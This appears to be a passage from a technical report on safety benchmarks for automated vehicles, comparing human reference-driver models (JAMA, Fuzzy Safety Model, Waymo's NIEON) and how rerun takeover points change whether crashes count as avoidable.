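People have disagreed for years about how high to set the level of competence. Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about anything more specific. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard. Others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one, or that meeting it would reduce collisions.

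The draft statement, published on 17 June 2026, chose equivalence and not something higher. The Department for Transport gave three main reasons:

- Nobody had defined a higher standard. Many of the behaviours that respondents listed for it, such as spotting hazards early, also fitted a careful and competent driver.
- A higher British standard could add requirements beyond the UN's.
- The extra work could delay authorisation, and with it the expected gains in safety.

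The government's public research moderately supported the choice. In six workshops across three locations, people accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They often found the phrase ambiguous, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as the benchmark. A DG Cities survey report, which the Department for Transport also cites, found that setting safety above this level could significantly increase public support. But one respondent to the government's call for evidence worried that people might drive aggressively around automated cars that seemed too cautious.

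The draft turns the standard into ten principles about behaviour, such as responding to hazards early and adapting to the weather. The National Law Review reports that, under one of them, any human data a manufacturer relies on should represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This brings the careful driver closer to the idealised one.

Such a benchmark could change how impressive existing evidence looks. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. Over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The department takes this as a sign that current systems outperform the average driver. But the human figures include crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from avoiding their mistakes, and the 85%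 figure doesn't show how its cars compare with a careful driver.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade association techUK backs the proposed level as "genuinely demanding" but asks for more guidance on applying it. The government still has to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect.

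### China's standard may or may not name a human driver

China announced a mandatory national safety standard for autonomous driving systems in August 2026. According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), it takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which can drive without supervision. Manufacturers must manage safety throughout a product's life and test their systems in simulation, at test sites and on roads. Level 3 vehicles must monitor whether the driver is ready to take control.

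China Daily mentions no human benchmark, but there is reason to expect one in the national rule. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the rule was based on the draft technical regulation, with more detailed provisions. A country can adopt just some of the UN text, though, so this doesn't establish that China kept the comparison with a competent and careful driver.

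### Should a faster machine get a human's excuses?

A human reference can hide faults in a machine that reacts faster than people do. The tested car in the stationary-car scenario reacts quickly, but its comfort setting limits its braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. Suppose again that the stationary car is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 60 metres ahead. The drivers from the start of this section give the tested car very different scores:

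| Reference | Reference stops in time at | Tested car crashes within that range at | Avoidable-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and careful human | 55–60 m | no distance | 0% |
| Idealised human | 45–60 m | 45–50 m | 5 / 15 = 33% |
| Best system available | 30–60 m | 30–50 m | 20 / 30 = 67% |

The car has a perfect score against the competent and careful driver, but it would stop in 35 metres and avoid three-quarters of its crashes if its engineers raised the braking limit to 8 m/s². Comparing it with a human doesn't reveal the weak braking, because the car's quick reaction makes up for it.

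Defenders of the human standard can reply that it is only a minimum. The UN texts use the words "at least", and Regulation 157 separately requires a system to avoid whatever collisions it safely can. A regulator could approve the car while its manufacturer used a stricter reference to keep looking for faults. This reply holds only if the manufacturer does keep looking, and it has little reason to do so after a score of 0%.

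The Department for Transport's argument about delay is stronger, but it concerns permission to drive. If a regulator rejects a car that drives better than most people, those people keep driving. A developer scoring a test doesn't face this trade-off, because a stricter reference gives them more failures to investigate without keeping any car off the road.

The argument that a higher standard can't be measured is weaker, because the Alliance for Automotive Innovation makes the same complaint about the competent and careful driver. The best system is in one respect easier to use, because it already exists as software and a tester could run it through the same scenarios if its owner agreed. But a competitor might well refuse, and a system built for one city may not work in another.

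The best system is also worse than a person at some things. It may brake sooner but misunderstand a police officer's hand signals, and a tester who used it as the only reference would excuse a mistake that any careful driver would avoid. The Department for Transport expects automated vehicles to introduce some risks of their own. A tester can account for this by using both the system and a careful driver as references, and counting a failure as avoidable if either one succeeds. The denominator must then include every scenario in which at least one succeeds.

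A standard tied to the best system also changes whenever someone builds a better one. Suppose last year's best system needed 40 metres to stop. It would have stopped in time at distances from 40 to 60 metres, and the tested car would have crashed in half of that range. This year's best system needs 30 metres, so the same car's avoidable-failure rate rises from 50% to 67%. A chart of yearly scores would show the car getting worse when only the reference had improved. The effect would be harsher in law, where a car that met the standard when it was approved could later fall below it because a competitor improved.

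Changes to the reference are easy to manage for test scores. The tester names a version and keeps it fixed for a series of comparisons. When a new version replaces it, the tester runs that version through the old scenarios and recalculates the old scores, without rerunning the agents if their results are on file. For approvals, a regulator could judge each car by the version in force at the time of application, but would then have to decide how long cars already on the road may rely on an outdated standard.

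Human standards can change too. The British government wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. Meeting that target would make the average crash rate harder to beat, even if much of the fall came from safer roads and cars and people drove no better. The competent and careful driver standard is more stable because it describes conduct rather than crash statistics.

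Given that stability and the drawbacks of delay, the competent and careful driver is a reasonable minimum standard for letting cars onto public roads. But it is too lenient to be the only reference for finding faults in a machine that reacts faster than a person. To find those faults, the developer also needs a reference that reacts at least as fast as the system under test.

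## How is a human reference driver built, and does it drive like a competent person?

A computer needs a numerical model of a "competent and careful" driver before it can compare a car with one. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) modeled a driver who waits a fixed time and then brakes hard. A second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes earlier and more gently. UN Regulation 157 offers both as guidance on which crashes an automated driving system should prevent. Waymo tests its cars against a third model, NIEON, whose response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear.

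### The Japanese model waits, then brakes hard

After perceiving a risk, JAMA's careful driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge it and 0.75 seconds to get the brake to act. Deceleration then rises steadily over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² and stays there.

Tran and colleagues say the 0.4 seconds comes from experiments with people, and the 0.75 seconds matches the figure Japanese police and courts use.

These numbers give the stopping distance for a car travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. The car travels 12.8 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the brakes act. While the braking builds up, it travels another 6.2 metres and slows to 8.8 m/s. Full braking then stops it in 8.8² / (2 × 7.6) = 5.1 metres. The total is about 24 metres, and the car covers more than half of that before it begins to slow.

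For any starting speed v that is high enough for the braking to reach full strength, the distance is

D = 1.15v + (0.6v − 7.6 × 0.6² / 6) + (v − 7.6 × 0.6 / 2)² / (2 × 7.6)

The three terms are the distances before braking, during the build-up and under full braking, with v in metres per second.

| Speed | Distance before the brakes act | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6.4 m | 3.6 m | 10.0 m |
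| 40 km/h | 12.8 m | 11.3 m | 24.1 m |
| 60 km/h | 19.2 m | 23.2 m | 42.3 m |
| 100 km/h | 31.9 m | 59.0 m | 90.9 m |

Suppose a pallet falls off a lorry in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h. If the pallet lands 25 metres ahead, the model driver stops in time, so an agent's crash into it counts as avoidable. If it lands 23 metres ahead, the model driver hits it too, so the agent's crash counts as unavoidable.

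At 23 metres the model driver's impact speed is already 15 km/h, and at 20 metres it is 28 km/h, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. An agent that hit the pallet at 40 km/h would be excused in both cases.

The boundary also depends on the numbers chosen for the model. If judging the risk took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.4, the model driver would need another 4.4 metres, and pallets at 25 to 28 metres would become unavoidable. Limiting braking to 5 m/s², as a wet road might, would have almost the same effect.

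The hardest part to specify is when the driver perceives the risk. A pallet is a hazard as soon as it lands, but a car in the next lane may be drifting or starting to change lanes. For these cut-ins, JAMA sets the perception time as the time the other car takes to move 0.375 metres sideways, but other situations need different rules.

### Using the model to label U-turns and swerves

JAMA's list of traffic situations includes oncoming cars that make a U-turn or swerve around an obstacle, but it doesn't specify how those cars move. Tran and colleagues had to define those movements before they could use the model as an avoidability oracle.

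In their U-turn scenarios, the oncoming car turns at full lock on a circle with a radius of 5 metres. The model driver perceives the risk when a corner of that car first crosses onto the driver's side of the road. A program then moves both cars forward in small time steps and checks whether they touch. If they don't, the scenario is avoidable. (One sentence after the formal definition gives this label the opposite meaning, but that must be a slip, since the definition agrees with the examples.)

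This explains why the boundary falls between 15 and 16 metres for a model driver at 20 km/h and a turning car at 10 km/h. The driver needs only 10 metres to stop, but the cars keep approaching each other until the turning car crosses over and the driver's clock starts, so the starting gap has to be longer. Tran and colleagues repeated the calculation for eight model-driver speeds and starting gaps of 9 to 50 metres. On a chart of speed against gap, a zigzag line separates avoidable from unavoidable scenarios.

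The 176 collisions in 426 runs mentioned earlier come from scenarios just on the avoidable side of such lines, with three runs of each scenario. Counted by system, they divide as follows:

| System | Collisions in U-turns | Collisions in swerves | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 9 of 72 | 44 of 72 | 53 of 144 (37%) |
| Autoware with emergency brake | 0 of 30 | 3 of 72 | 3 of 102 (3%) |
| LAV | 6 of 12 | 0 of 18 | 6 of 30 (20%) |
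| TransFuser | 1 of 12 | 18 of 18 | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| InterFuser | 6 of 12 | 17 of 18 | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Latent TransFuser, Late Fusion and Geometric Fusion, each | 6 of 12 | 18 of 18 | 24 of 30 (80%) |

The last column is each system's avoidable-failure rate. The systems can't be ranked by these rates, because the six agents that learned to drive from data ran only at 14 km/h, while Autoware also ran at up to 40 km/h. At 14 km/h, Autoware crashed in 5 of 30 runs, all in swerves, and LAV, the best of the six, crashed in 6 of 30, all in U-turns.

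The comparison between the two versions of Autoware is cleaner. One version adds a simple rule that triggers emergency braking when the estimated time to a collision falls below two seconds. Tran and colleagues ran both versions in the same 34 scenarios, and the rule cut crashes from 53 to 3 in 102 runs. So in most of those crashes, Autoware had enough information to brake in time but didn't.

Tran and colleagues blame much of this on poor prediction. In one U-turn crash, Autoware located the other car fairly accurately but predicted that it would cut diagonally across the lanes and leave the road. Autoware corrected this prediction 0.7 seconds before impact, less time than the model driver takes to apply the brake.

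A calculated label could be wrong in practice, for example if the model driver brakes harder than a simulated car can. Tran and colleagues therefore confirmed that at least one system had got through every scenario without a collision. This supports the "avoidable" labels, but only in simulation, and one success in three attempts was enough. They tested no scenarios labelled unavoidable, so the check can't reveal crashes that were wrongly given that label, such as those that steering would have prevented.

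Some of the successes were also very narrow. In the nine swerve runs with Autoware at 30 km/h and the oncoming car at 10 km/h, Autoware never crashed, so the avoidable-failure rate is zero. But in every run the two cars came within 0.2 seconds of a collision.

### The Fuzzy Safety Model brakes earlier and by degrees

The driver in JAMA's model either does nothing or makes an emergency stop. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* objects that this leaves out defensive driving. A good driver who sees a van edging towards the lane eases off before there is an emergency. The paper proposes the Fuzzy Safety Model to imitate this behaviour.

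*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how the fuzzy model works. The name refers to fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "too close" can be partly true. The model first checks whether the other car might move into its path, and then whether that would leave too short a gap ahead. If both are possible, it calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score measures how far the car has departed from defensive driving, and the critical score rises above zero when a crash is imminent.

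While the critical score is zero, braking is proportional to the proactive score and reaches at most 4 m/s², a comfortable rate, so a proactive score of 0.5 gives 2 m/s². Once the critical score rises above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s². This is still gentler than the JAMA driver's 7.6 m/s², so this driver does better only by braking earlier.

A hypothetical cut-in shows how much braking early can help. A car travels at 30 m/s, and a van in the next lane is 35 metres ahead at 20 m/s. The van drifts towards the line for two seconds and then crosses it. A driver who ignores the drift is 15 metres behind the van when it crosses, and still closing at 10 m/s. With JAMA's reaction time and braking, that driver needs a gap of 21 metres to slow to the van's speed, so the crash is unavoidable. A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² during the drift is 19 metres behind when the van crosses, closing at 6 m/s,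 and can avoid the crash because the gap needed is only 11 metres.

*Driver models* compares the Fuzzy Safety Model with three others, including the two that Regulation 157 used at the time. It finds that anticipation is very important for reducing the number of unpreventable scenarios, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model was the best of the four at classifying real traffic. The researchers who ran this comparison had also designed the Fuzzy Safety Model. Olleja and colleagues point out that the traffic was ordinary motorway driving. Such driving seldom includes emergencies, and a driver model used to label crashes has to be right in emergencies.

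### Do the UN models brake when people do?

Olleja and colleagues tested both UN models on 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in and the driver avoided it by braking. The near-crashes came from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on American roads.

For each near-crash, they reconstructed the other car's path from the video. They then removed the volunteer's braking and tested each model in its place, so that the car kept a constant speed unless the model braked. The other car repeated its recorded path whatever the model did. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

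| | JAMA's careful driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the volunteer | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without crashing | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Didn't brake, without crashing | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the volunteer | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

JAMA's driver crashed in three of the 24 events that needed a response, and the volunteers crashed in none. All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways relatively fast. Olleja and colleagues suggest two related reasons. The model detects a lane change only from the other car's position, and its reaction time stays the same however sudden the manoeuvre is.

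For example, suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of its lane. It reaches the line after moving 0.85 metres sideways. In the UN version of the model, the reaction time starts once the car is 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. If the car moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, it is only 10 centimetres over the line when JAMA's driver starts to brake. At 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 metres over the line. The driver therefore brakes later, relative to when the car crosses the line, in faster cut-ins, which leave less time to react.

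The UN version can delay braking further because, after the reaction time, the model driver brakes only if the time to collision is under two seconds. In three of the four events without braking, the other car sped up enough that this condition was never met.

The volunteers were not exceptionally good drivers. In an earlier version of the paper, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) note that 66% of the drivers in their sample were under 35, and that less experienced drivers tend to spot hazards more slowly. SHRP2 also found its near-crashes mostly by looking for harsh braking or swerving, so it missed drivers who saw trouble coming and slowed gently. Other choices, such as leaving out events involving distraction, had the opposite effect. Olleja and colleagues can't be certain of the overall effect, but they believe the volunteers were closer to average drivers, or worse, than to competent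 and careful ones. A model of a careful driver should therefore have braked before most of them.

For the same reason, braking 0.7 seconds before the volunteers is not necessarily a fault in the Fuzzy Safety Model. The situations in which it brakes are better evidence that it overreacts. In one event, it braked when the other car was still two lanes away. A competent driver doesn't slow down for every small drift, but in ordinary traffic, according to Olleja and colleagues, the model often braked for cars in the next lane that never crossed the line.

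The study covers only cut-ins where the volunteer responded by braking, and three crashes are too few to estimate how often JAMA's driver would fail on the road. But a single clear case is enough to show that the model can fail where an ordinary driver succeeds.

### How the wrong timing changes the labels

The two models' errors distort the score in opposite directions. JAMA's driver makes too many failures look unavoidable. If an agent crashed only in the same three events, its avoidable-failure rate against JAMA's driver would be 0 / 35 = 0%. Ordinary drivers avoided those three crashes, but the events would drop out of both the failures and the denominator. Against the Fuzzy Safety Model or the volunteers, the rate would be 3 / 38 = 7.9%.

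The choice of model hardly affects the rate for an agent that never brakes, which is 21 / 35 = 60% against JAMA's driver and 24 / 38 = 63% against the Fuzzy Safety Model. A flawed reference most affects the score of a good agent, whose few failures are likely to be in the hardest scenarios.

The Fuzzy Safety Model may lead to too many crashes being labeled avoidable. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly within its lane, as cars often do, and cuts in sharply a second or two later. The Fuzzy Safety Model avoids the crash because it has already slowed down in response to the drift. A competent driver might reasonably have ignored the drift and then had no time to stop. The crash would still be labeled "avoidable", even though the label is supposed to mean that a competent driver would have avoided it.

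An agent built to match such a reference might also brake for every small drift. Olleja and colleagues worry that this would annoy passengers and make the car harder for other drivers to predict. A tester can limit the problem by counting needless braking as a failure too, but the reference would then have to pass the same test.

The 38 near-crashes can't show how often the Fuzzy Safety Model's labels are too strict. The volunteer avoided a crash in every one, so none could test whether the model avoids crashes that a person didn't. Olleja and colleagues recommend also testing driver models on real crashes.

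They also suggest giving both models some measure of urgency, such as how fast the other car is moving sideways. Olleja's doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (2026), describes a modified rule for deciding when a lane change begins, which adds a threshold for sideways speed to the existing one for position. In the example above, a speed threshold could start the model's fixed 1.15-second wait almost at once for the faster car. That would save only about a quarter of a second, though, because the wait itself would be no shorter.

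Olleja also distinguishes models of one driver from models of a whole population. A single-driver model with fixed values gives a yes-or-no label. A population model runs the same scenario with many different reaction times and braking strengths to estimate what share of drivers would have crashed. The population model suits the failure-probability definition better, and would also show when a label is close to the boundary, which a single-driver model can't do.

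### NIEON's response time depends on the situation

Waymo's NIEON model ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict") represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that nobody drives so consistently. They don't use a fixed reaction time because people respond at different speeds in different situations, and because it is often unclear when to start timing the response.

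*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the idea behind the solution. A driver has expectations about what other road users will do. Response time is measured from the first evidence that contradicts those expectations, and the driver responds once enough of this evidence has built up.

Waymo turns this into a formula by studying recordings of real drivers. For each type of scenario, it writes down what the driver would expect at first and the surprising alternative. When a car follows another, for instance, the driver might expect the one in front to keep its speed, and the alternative is that it is braking hard. People who review the recordings mark when the evidence for the alternative begins and when it is complete. The time between the two marks is the ramp-up time. Waymo then fits a straight line to the drivers' responses:

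response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Suppose the intercept is 0.4 seconds and the slope is 0.7 (both numbers are invented). If a car ahead brakes so hard that the evidence is complete in half a second, the response takes 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.75 seconds. If a car drifts across and the evidence takes two seconds to build up, the response takes 1.8 seconds. JAMA's driver would take 1.15 seconds to start braking in either case.

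The line gives NIEON one response time for each scenario, although real drivers vary. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing the intercept works much like choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers. If Waymo raised the invented intercept by 0.2 seconds, NIEON would travel another 2.2 metres at 40 km/h before responding, and more crashes would count as unavoidable. Waymo therefore chooses how strict a standard its cars have to meet. It says it bases this choice on the minimum level of acceptable risk.

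Once NIEON responds, it brakes harder than JAMA's driver. Its braking reaches 8.3 m/s² in about 0.3 seconds. Waymo derived both figures from human crashes and near-crashes. From 40 km/h, NIEON stops 9.0 metres after the brakes begin to act, compared with 11.3 metres for JAMA's driver. NIEON could take nearly 1.4 seconds to respond and still stop within JAMA's 24 metres.

NIEON can also steer. Scanlon and colleagues simulate three responses to each conflict: braking in a straight line, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right. A swerve aims for a point 4 metres to the side and a little over one second's travel ahead. They discard any swerve that would leave the road or hit something beside it. NIEON can therefore avoid some crashes that a reference driver limited to braking cannot.

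### Waymo's test on fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's system with NIEON in simulations of real fatal crashes. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, then dropped those with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads outside the system's operating area, which left 72.

Waymo put its simulated car in the place of the original drivers. In 39 cases, the original driver had been responding to someone else's unexpected move. The Waymo car avoided 20 of these crashes without any urgent action, for example by slowing down early. In three, another vehicle hit it from behind, and Scanlon and colleagues judged that there was nothing it could have done. The other 16 needed hard braking or swerving. They also tested NIEON in these 16 cases, starting it from the position and speed the Waymo car had reached.

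| | NIEON avoids the crash | NIEON crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waymo avoids the crash** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Waymo crashes** | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | 10 | 6 | 16 |

Waymo's system prevented 12 of the 16 crashes (75%) and NIEON prevented 10 (62.5%). The system cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% compared with the original crashes, and NIEON cut it by 84%. In the six cases where at least one of them crashed, the estimated risk was always lower with Waymo's system, mainly because it responded sooner.

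In the terms used here, the system's raw failure rate was 4 / 16 = 25%, and its avoidable-failure rate was 0 / 10 = 0%. But ten scenarios are too few to establish that avoidable failures are rare. A system that failed in a quarter of such scenarios would have about a 6% chance of avoiding failure in all ten. The gap between the two prevention rates also comes from only two crashes.

Waymo took some steps to make the test fairer, but it was still testing its own system, in its own simulator, against a reference it had designed. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use them or why, and the simulation assumed that the system's software ran unusually slowly. An independent tester could learn more by running the same 16 cases with several intercepts and reporting how slow NIEON has to be before Waymo's four crashes all count as unavoidable.

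All six of NIEON's crashes involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and in three of them it hadn't begun to brake or swerve by the time of impact. A sober driver watching the road might have done no better, but these cases can't show whether that's true, because the original drivers all crashed and, according to police reports, many of the people involved were impaired. The 38 near-crashes have the opposite problem, since the human drivers avoided a crash in all of them. Testing whether NIEON drives like a competent person would require both crashes and near-crashes, with drivers who were sober and looking at the road.

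## From what moment should the reference policy take over?

The takeover point is the moment in a rerun when the reference policy replaces the tested agent. Moving it by a few seconds can change a crash from unavoidable to avoidable. In Waymo's test on fatal crashes, NIEON started from the position and speed the Waymo car had already reached.

### A car takes a blind corner too fast

Suppose a car approaches a blind corner at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A van has broken down just past the corner and comes into view only when the car is 24 metres away. The car can't steer around it because there is a wall on one side and oncoming traffic on the other. The car holds its speed and hits the van 1.2 seconds after the van comes into view.

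The reference policy takes one second to react to anything it sees. It brakes at 8 m/s² in an emergency and at 3 m/s² when it slows for a corner. If it takes over one second before impact, travelling at 20 m/s, it is 20 metres from the van and hits it before starting to brake. Even a driver who reacted instantly would hit the van, because stopping from that speed takes 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

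If the reference policy takes over five seconds before impact, it is 100 metres from the van and 76 metres from the point where the van comes into view. It has no information about the van, but it can see the corner. It could stop from 12 m/s in 12 + 12² / (2 × 8) = 21 metres, less than the 24 metres it will be able to see, so it slows to 12 m/s. It travels 20 metres while reacting and 43 while slowing, so it reaches that speed 13 metres before the van comes into view. When the van appears, it brakes and stops 3 metres short.

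| Takeover before impact | Reference's speed when it hits the van | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | no collision | avoidable |
| 4 s | no collision | avoidable |
| 3 s | 32 km/h | unavoidable |
| 2 s | 55 km/h | unavoidable |
| 1 s | 72 km/h | unavoidable |

Every row describes the same crash, but the label changes at about 3.5 seconds. The car's mistake was to enter the corner too fast. If the reference policy takes over after that mistake, the crash is labeled unavoidable and the mistake isn't counted against the car.

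A tester who reruns the crash from several takeover points can report the 3.5 seconds as well as the label. That time marks the last moment when this reference policy could still have prevented the crash, so an engineer knows to look at what the car was doing then, while the van was still out of sight.

### An early takeover requires more of the reference

The five-second takeover helps only because this reference slows for corners. JAMA's driver and NIEON respond only after a hazard appears, so either would approach this corner at 20 m/s and hit the van, however early it took over.

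A very early takeover creates the opposite problem, because a reference that starts from the beginning of the journey can avoid the crash by never leaving the garage, taking another road or driving at walking pace. As under the some-policy definition, the tester has to count failing to arrive as a failure, and should also set a time limit. A careful driver can meet a reasonable limit, since slowing for this corner and speeding up again adds only about three seconds.

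Because of those three seconds, luck can still determine whether the reference crashes later. Suppose another car runs a red light further along the road and hits the tested car. The reference reaches the junction three seconds later, after the other car has gone. The crash counts as avoidable, although the reference did nothing to avoid the other car. If the other car had run the light three seconds later, the delay would have put the reference in its path.

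### Where testers start the rerun

The simplest practice is to rewind every crash by a fixed time, such as the two seconds Nishiyama and colleagues use. This is easy to automate, but two seconds can be enough time to stop at one speed and too little at another. Suppose a car drives into a lorry that has been in plain view for ten seconds, and JAMA's driver takes control two seconds before impact. At 20 km/h, the lorry is 11 metres away and the driver needs 10 metres to stop, so the crash counts as avoidable. At 40 km/h, the lorry is 22 metres away and the driver needs 24, so the crash counts as unavoidable.

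Another practice is to have the reference policy take over when the conflict begins, but researchers define conflicts differently. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a conflict as two vehicles approaching the same place within a short time of each other. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* covers conflicts that begin with another road user's surprising move and need urgent evasive action.

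*Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) uses a "point of reaction", the earliest moment at which the responding driver could have recognised the conflict. When a cyclist rides out at a junction, for example, the paper measures reaction time from when the cyclist has crossed the stop line and is visible to the driver. It warns that measured reaction times are very sensitive to this choice. If an all-knowing observer sets the starting time, some drivers have negative reaction times because they responded to an earlier clue.

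At the blind corner, the driver cannot recognise the danger until the van comes into view, 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car is going too fast to stop, so the crash counts as unavoidable if the rerun starts at the onset of the conflict.

The third practice is to rerun the whole scenario. Scanlon and colleagues did this by putting the Waymo car in the place of human drivers in fatal crashes. The car approached at its own speed and obeyed traffic signals. They then shifted the timing so that the car and the other vehicle still approached the collision point together. This removes the luck of arriving early or late, but the rerun no longer exactly matches the original event.

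The Waymo car replaced the 39 drivers who had been responding to somebody else and 52 who had started the conflict, for example by ignoring a traffic signal. It avoided a collision without urgent braking or swerving in 72 of these 91 cases (79%), including all 52 in which the human had started the conflict. The car would have received no credit for those 52 cases if the test had begun when the conflict did.

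### NIEON measures only the last evasive action

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish conflict avoidance, such as slowing down for a blind corner, from collision avoidance, such as braking hard to escape a conflict with the van. NIEON only does collision avoidance, so it starts in whatever situation the tested car's earlier driving created. Waymo designed the comparison this way to isolate how well its system responds once a conflict has begun.

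The inherited speed affected one of the 16 cases in which both were tested. In the original crash, the human driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned left across the road. The Waymo car drove at the limit, so NIEON did too, and NIEON couldn't slow to below the human's impact speed before the collision. Because of the higher starting speed, its estimated risk of serious injury was slightly higher than in the original crash.

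Inheritance causes a larger error when a system habitually gets into situations where it can no longer avoid failure. Suppose car A takes 100 corners like the one above at 12 m/s and always stops in time, while car B takes them at 20 m/s and always crashes. If the reference takes over when the van appears, it inherits car A's 12 m/s and stops, but it inherits car B's 20 m/s and crashes. The avoidable-failure rate counts only scenarios where the reference succeeds, so car A's rate is 0 / 100 = 0% and car B's is 0 / 0, which is undefined. If the reference took over five seconds before impact, car B's rate would be 100%.

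If the reference policy takes over when the conflict begins, each agent's earlier driving determines the starting speed and position, and therefore how hard the test is. This breaks the rule that two agents should face the same scenarios.

Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that NIEON doesn't test how well a car avoids conflicts, and suggest adding a reference model that does. Waymo (2026) has since announced a more advanced model called ReD (Reference Driver), but describes it, like NIEON, as a benchmark for collision avoidance.

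### Waymo's car stayed out of the conflicts it was meant to face

Waymo had a related problem on the test track. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues report trying some of the hardest standard tests for driver-assistance systems from NHTSA and Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings. These tests are meant to show how a car responds in an emergency, but most could not be run as designed because the Waymo car never entered the conflict.

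In one test, a child-sized mannequin came out from behind two parked cars. The Waymo car had detected the mannequin before it went behind them, and slowed down early. In another test, the car ahead changed lanes, exposing a stationary vehicle, but the Waymo car had already detected that vehicle over the other car's roof.

The testers changed the tests until the car had to react urgently. They added parked vehicles to hide the mannequin, and put objects under those vehicles because the car's sensors could detect the mannequin through the gap underneath. They used a taller vehicle to hide the stationary one. They also removed a junction and a stop sign from the car's digital map, so that it wouldn't slow down for them. In a test where another vehicle cuts in, they reduced the distance from 7.5 metres to as little as 3. The Waymo car avoided a collision in every run, with or without these changes.

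A passenger is better off staying out of the conflict. A test that counts only emergency responses gives no credit for that, and altering the test leaves the early caution unmeasured, much as a late takeover does.

But slowing down early isn't always a sign of skill. Schnelle and colleagues report that some of the car's slow-downs were "spurious", caused by uncertainty about whether the vehicles beside it were parked or standing in a traffic lane. A car that slowed for every parked vehicle would enter few conflicts but be a nuisance in a city, which is another reason to score progress on the task as well as collisions.

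### Do other road users react in the rerun?

Once the reference drives differently from the tested agent, the tester has to decide how other road users behave. They can repeat their original movements whatever the reference does (a recorded rerun), or simulated drivers can respond to the reference (a reactive rerun).

The choice between a recorded and a reactive rerun can change whether a crash counts as avoidable. Suppose a lorry was following 15 metres behind the car that took the blind corner at 20 m/s. Five seconds before impact, the reference policy takes over and slows the car to 12 m/s. In a recorded rerun, the lorry continues at 20 m/s and hits the car from behind before the van comes into view. The reference policy has failed, so the original crash counts as unavoidable. In a reactive rerun, the lorry driver sees the car slowing and brakes gently, the car stops behind the van, and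 the original crash counts as avoidable.

Recorded reruns can also create conflicts that never happened. Roy-Singh and colleagues at the self-driving company Nuro describe a safety driver who takes control of a test car and lets another vehicle go first. In the rerun, the software keeps control and uses its right of way. The recorded vehicle still goes first, so it seems to ignore the test car's right of way.

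Waymo has used reruns of this kind to estimate crashes that its safety drivers prevented. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulated what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken control. According to Scanlon and colleagues, 29 of the 47 contacts with other road users or objects in the 2019 data were simulated and 18 were real.

In another of Nuro's reruns, the simulated car isn't where the recorded one had been, so a driver in the next lane cuts in when the two vehicles are almost side by side. The simulated car edges away and slows, but they still collide. Roy-Singh and colleagues estimate that 56% of attentive human drivers in its place would have avoided the collision, and treat the case as a chance to improve the software. That may be right, but a real driver in the other vehicle might have noticed the car alongside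 and stayed in lane, and there would have been no conflict to score.

Nuro's method estimates the probability of a collision by using a population model of human drivers to simulate how the responding driver might react. In one rerun, Nuro's car turned right into traffic and then stopped unnecessarily. The approaching driver in the recording didn't react, so the simulator flagged a conflict. When the researchers added human responses, 91.5% of them avoided a collision and the rest led to a collision that caused an injury.

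Roy-Singh and colleagues checked the method on 82 scenes from SHRP2, the study of American drivers that also supplied the 38 near-crashes. Of the 82 scenes, 17 had ended in a collision. The model predicted 17.2 collisions, whereas a version in which the responding driver never braked predicted 34. This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had picked the scenes to represent the range of human responses. The model did much worse on 168 scenes from dashboard cameras, predicting 79 collisions when there had been 131. The researchers attribute this partly to the unusually high share of collisions in that set.

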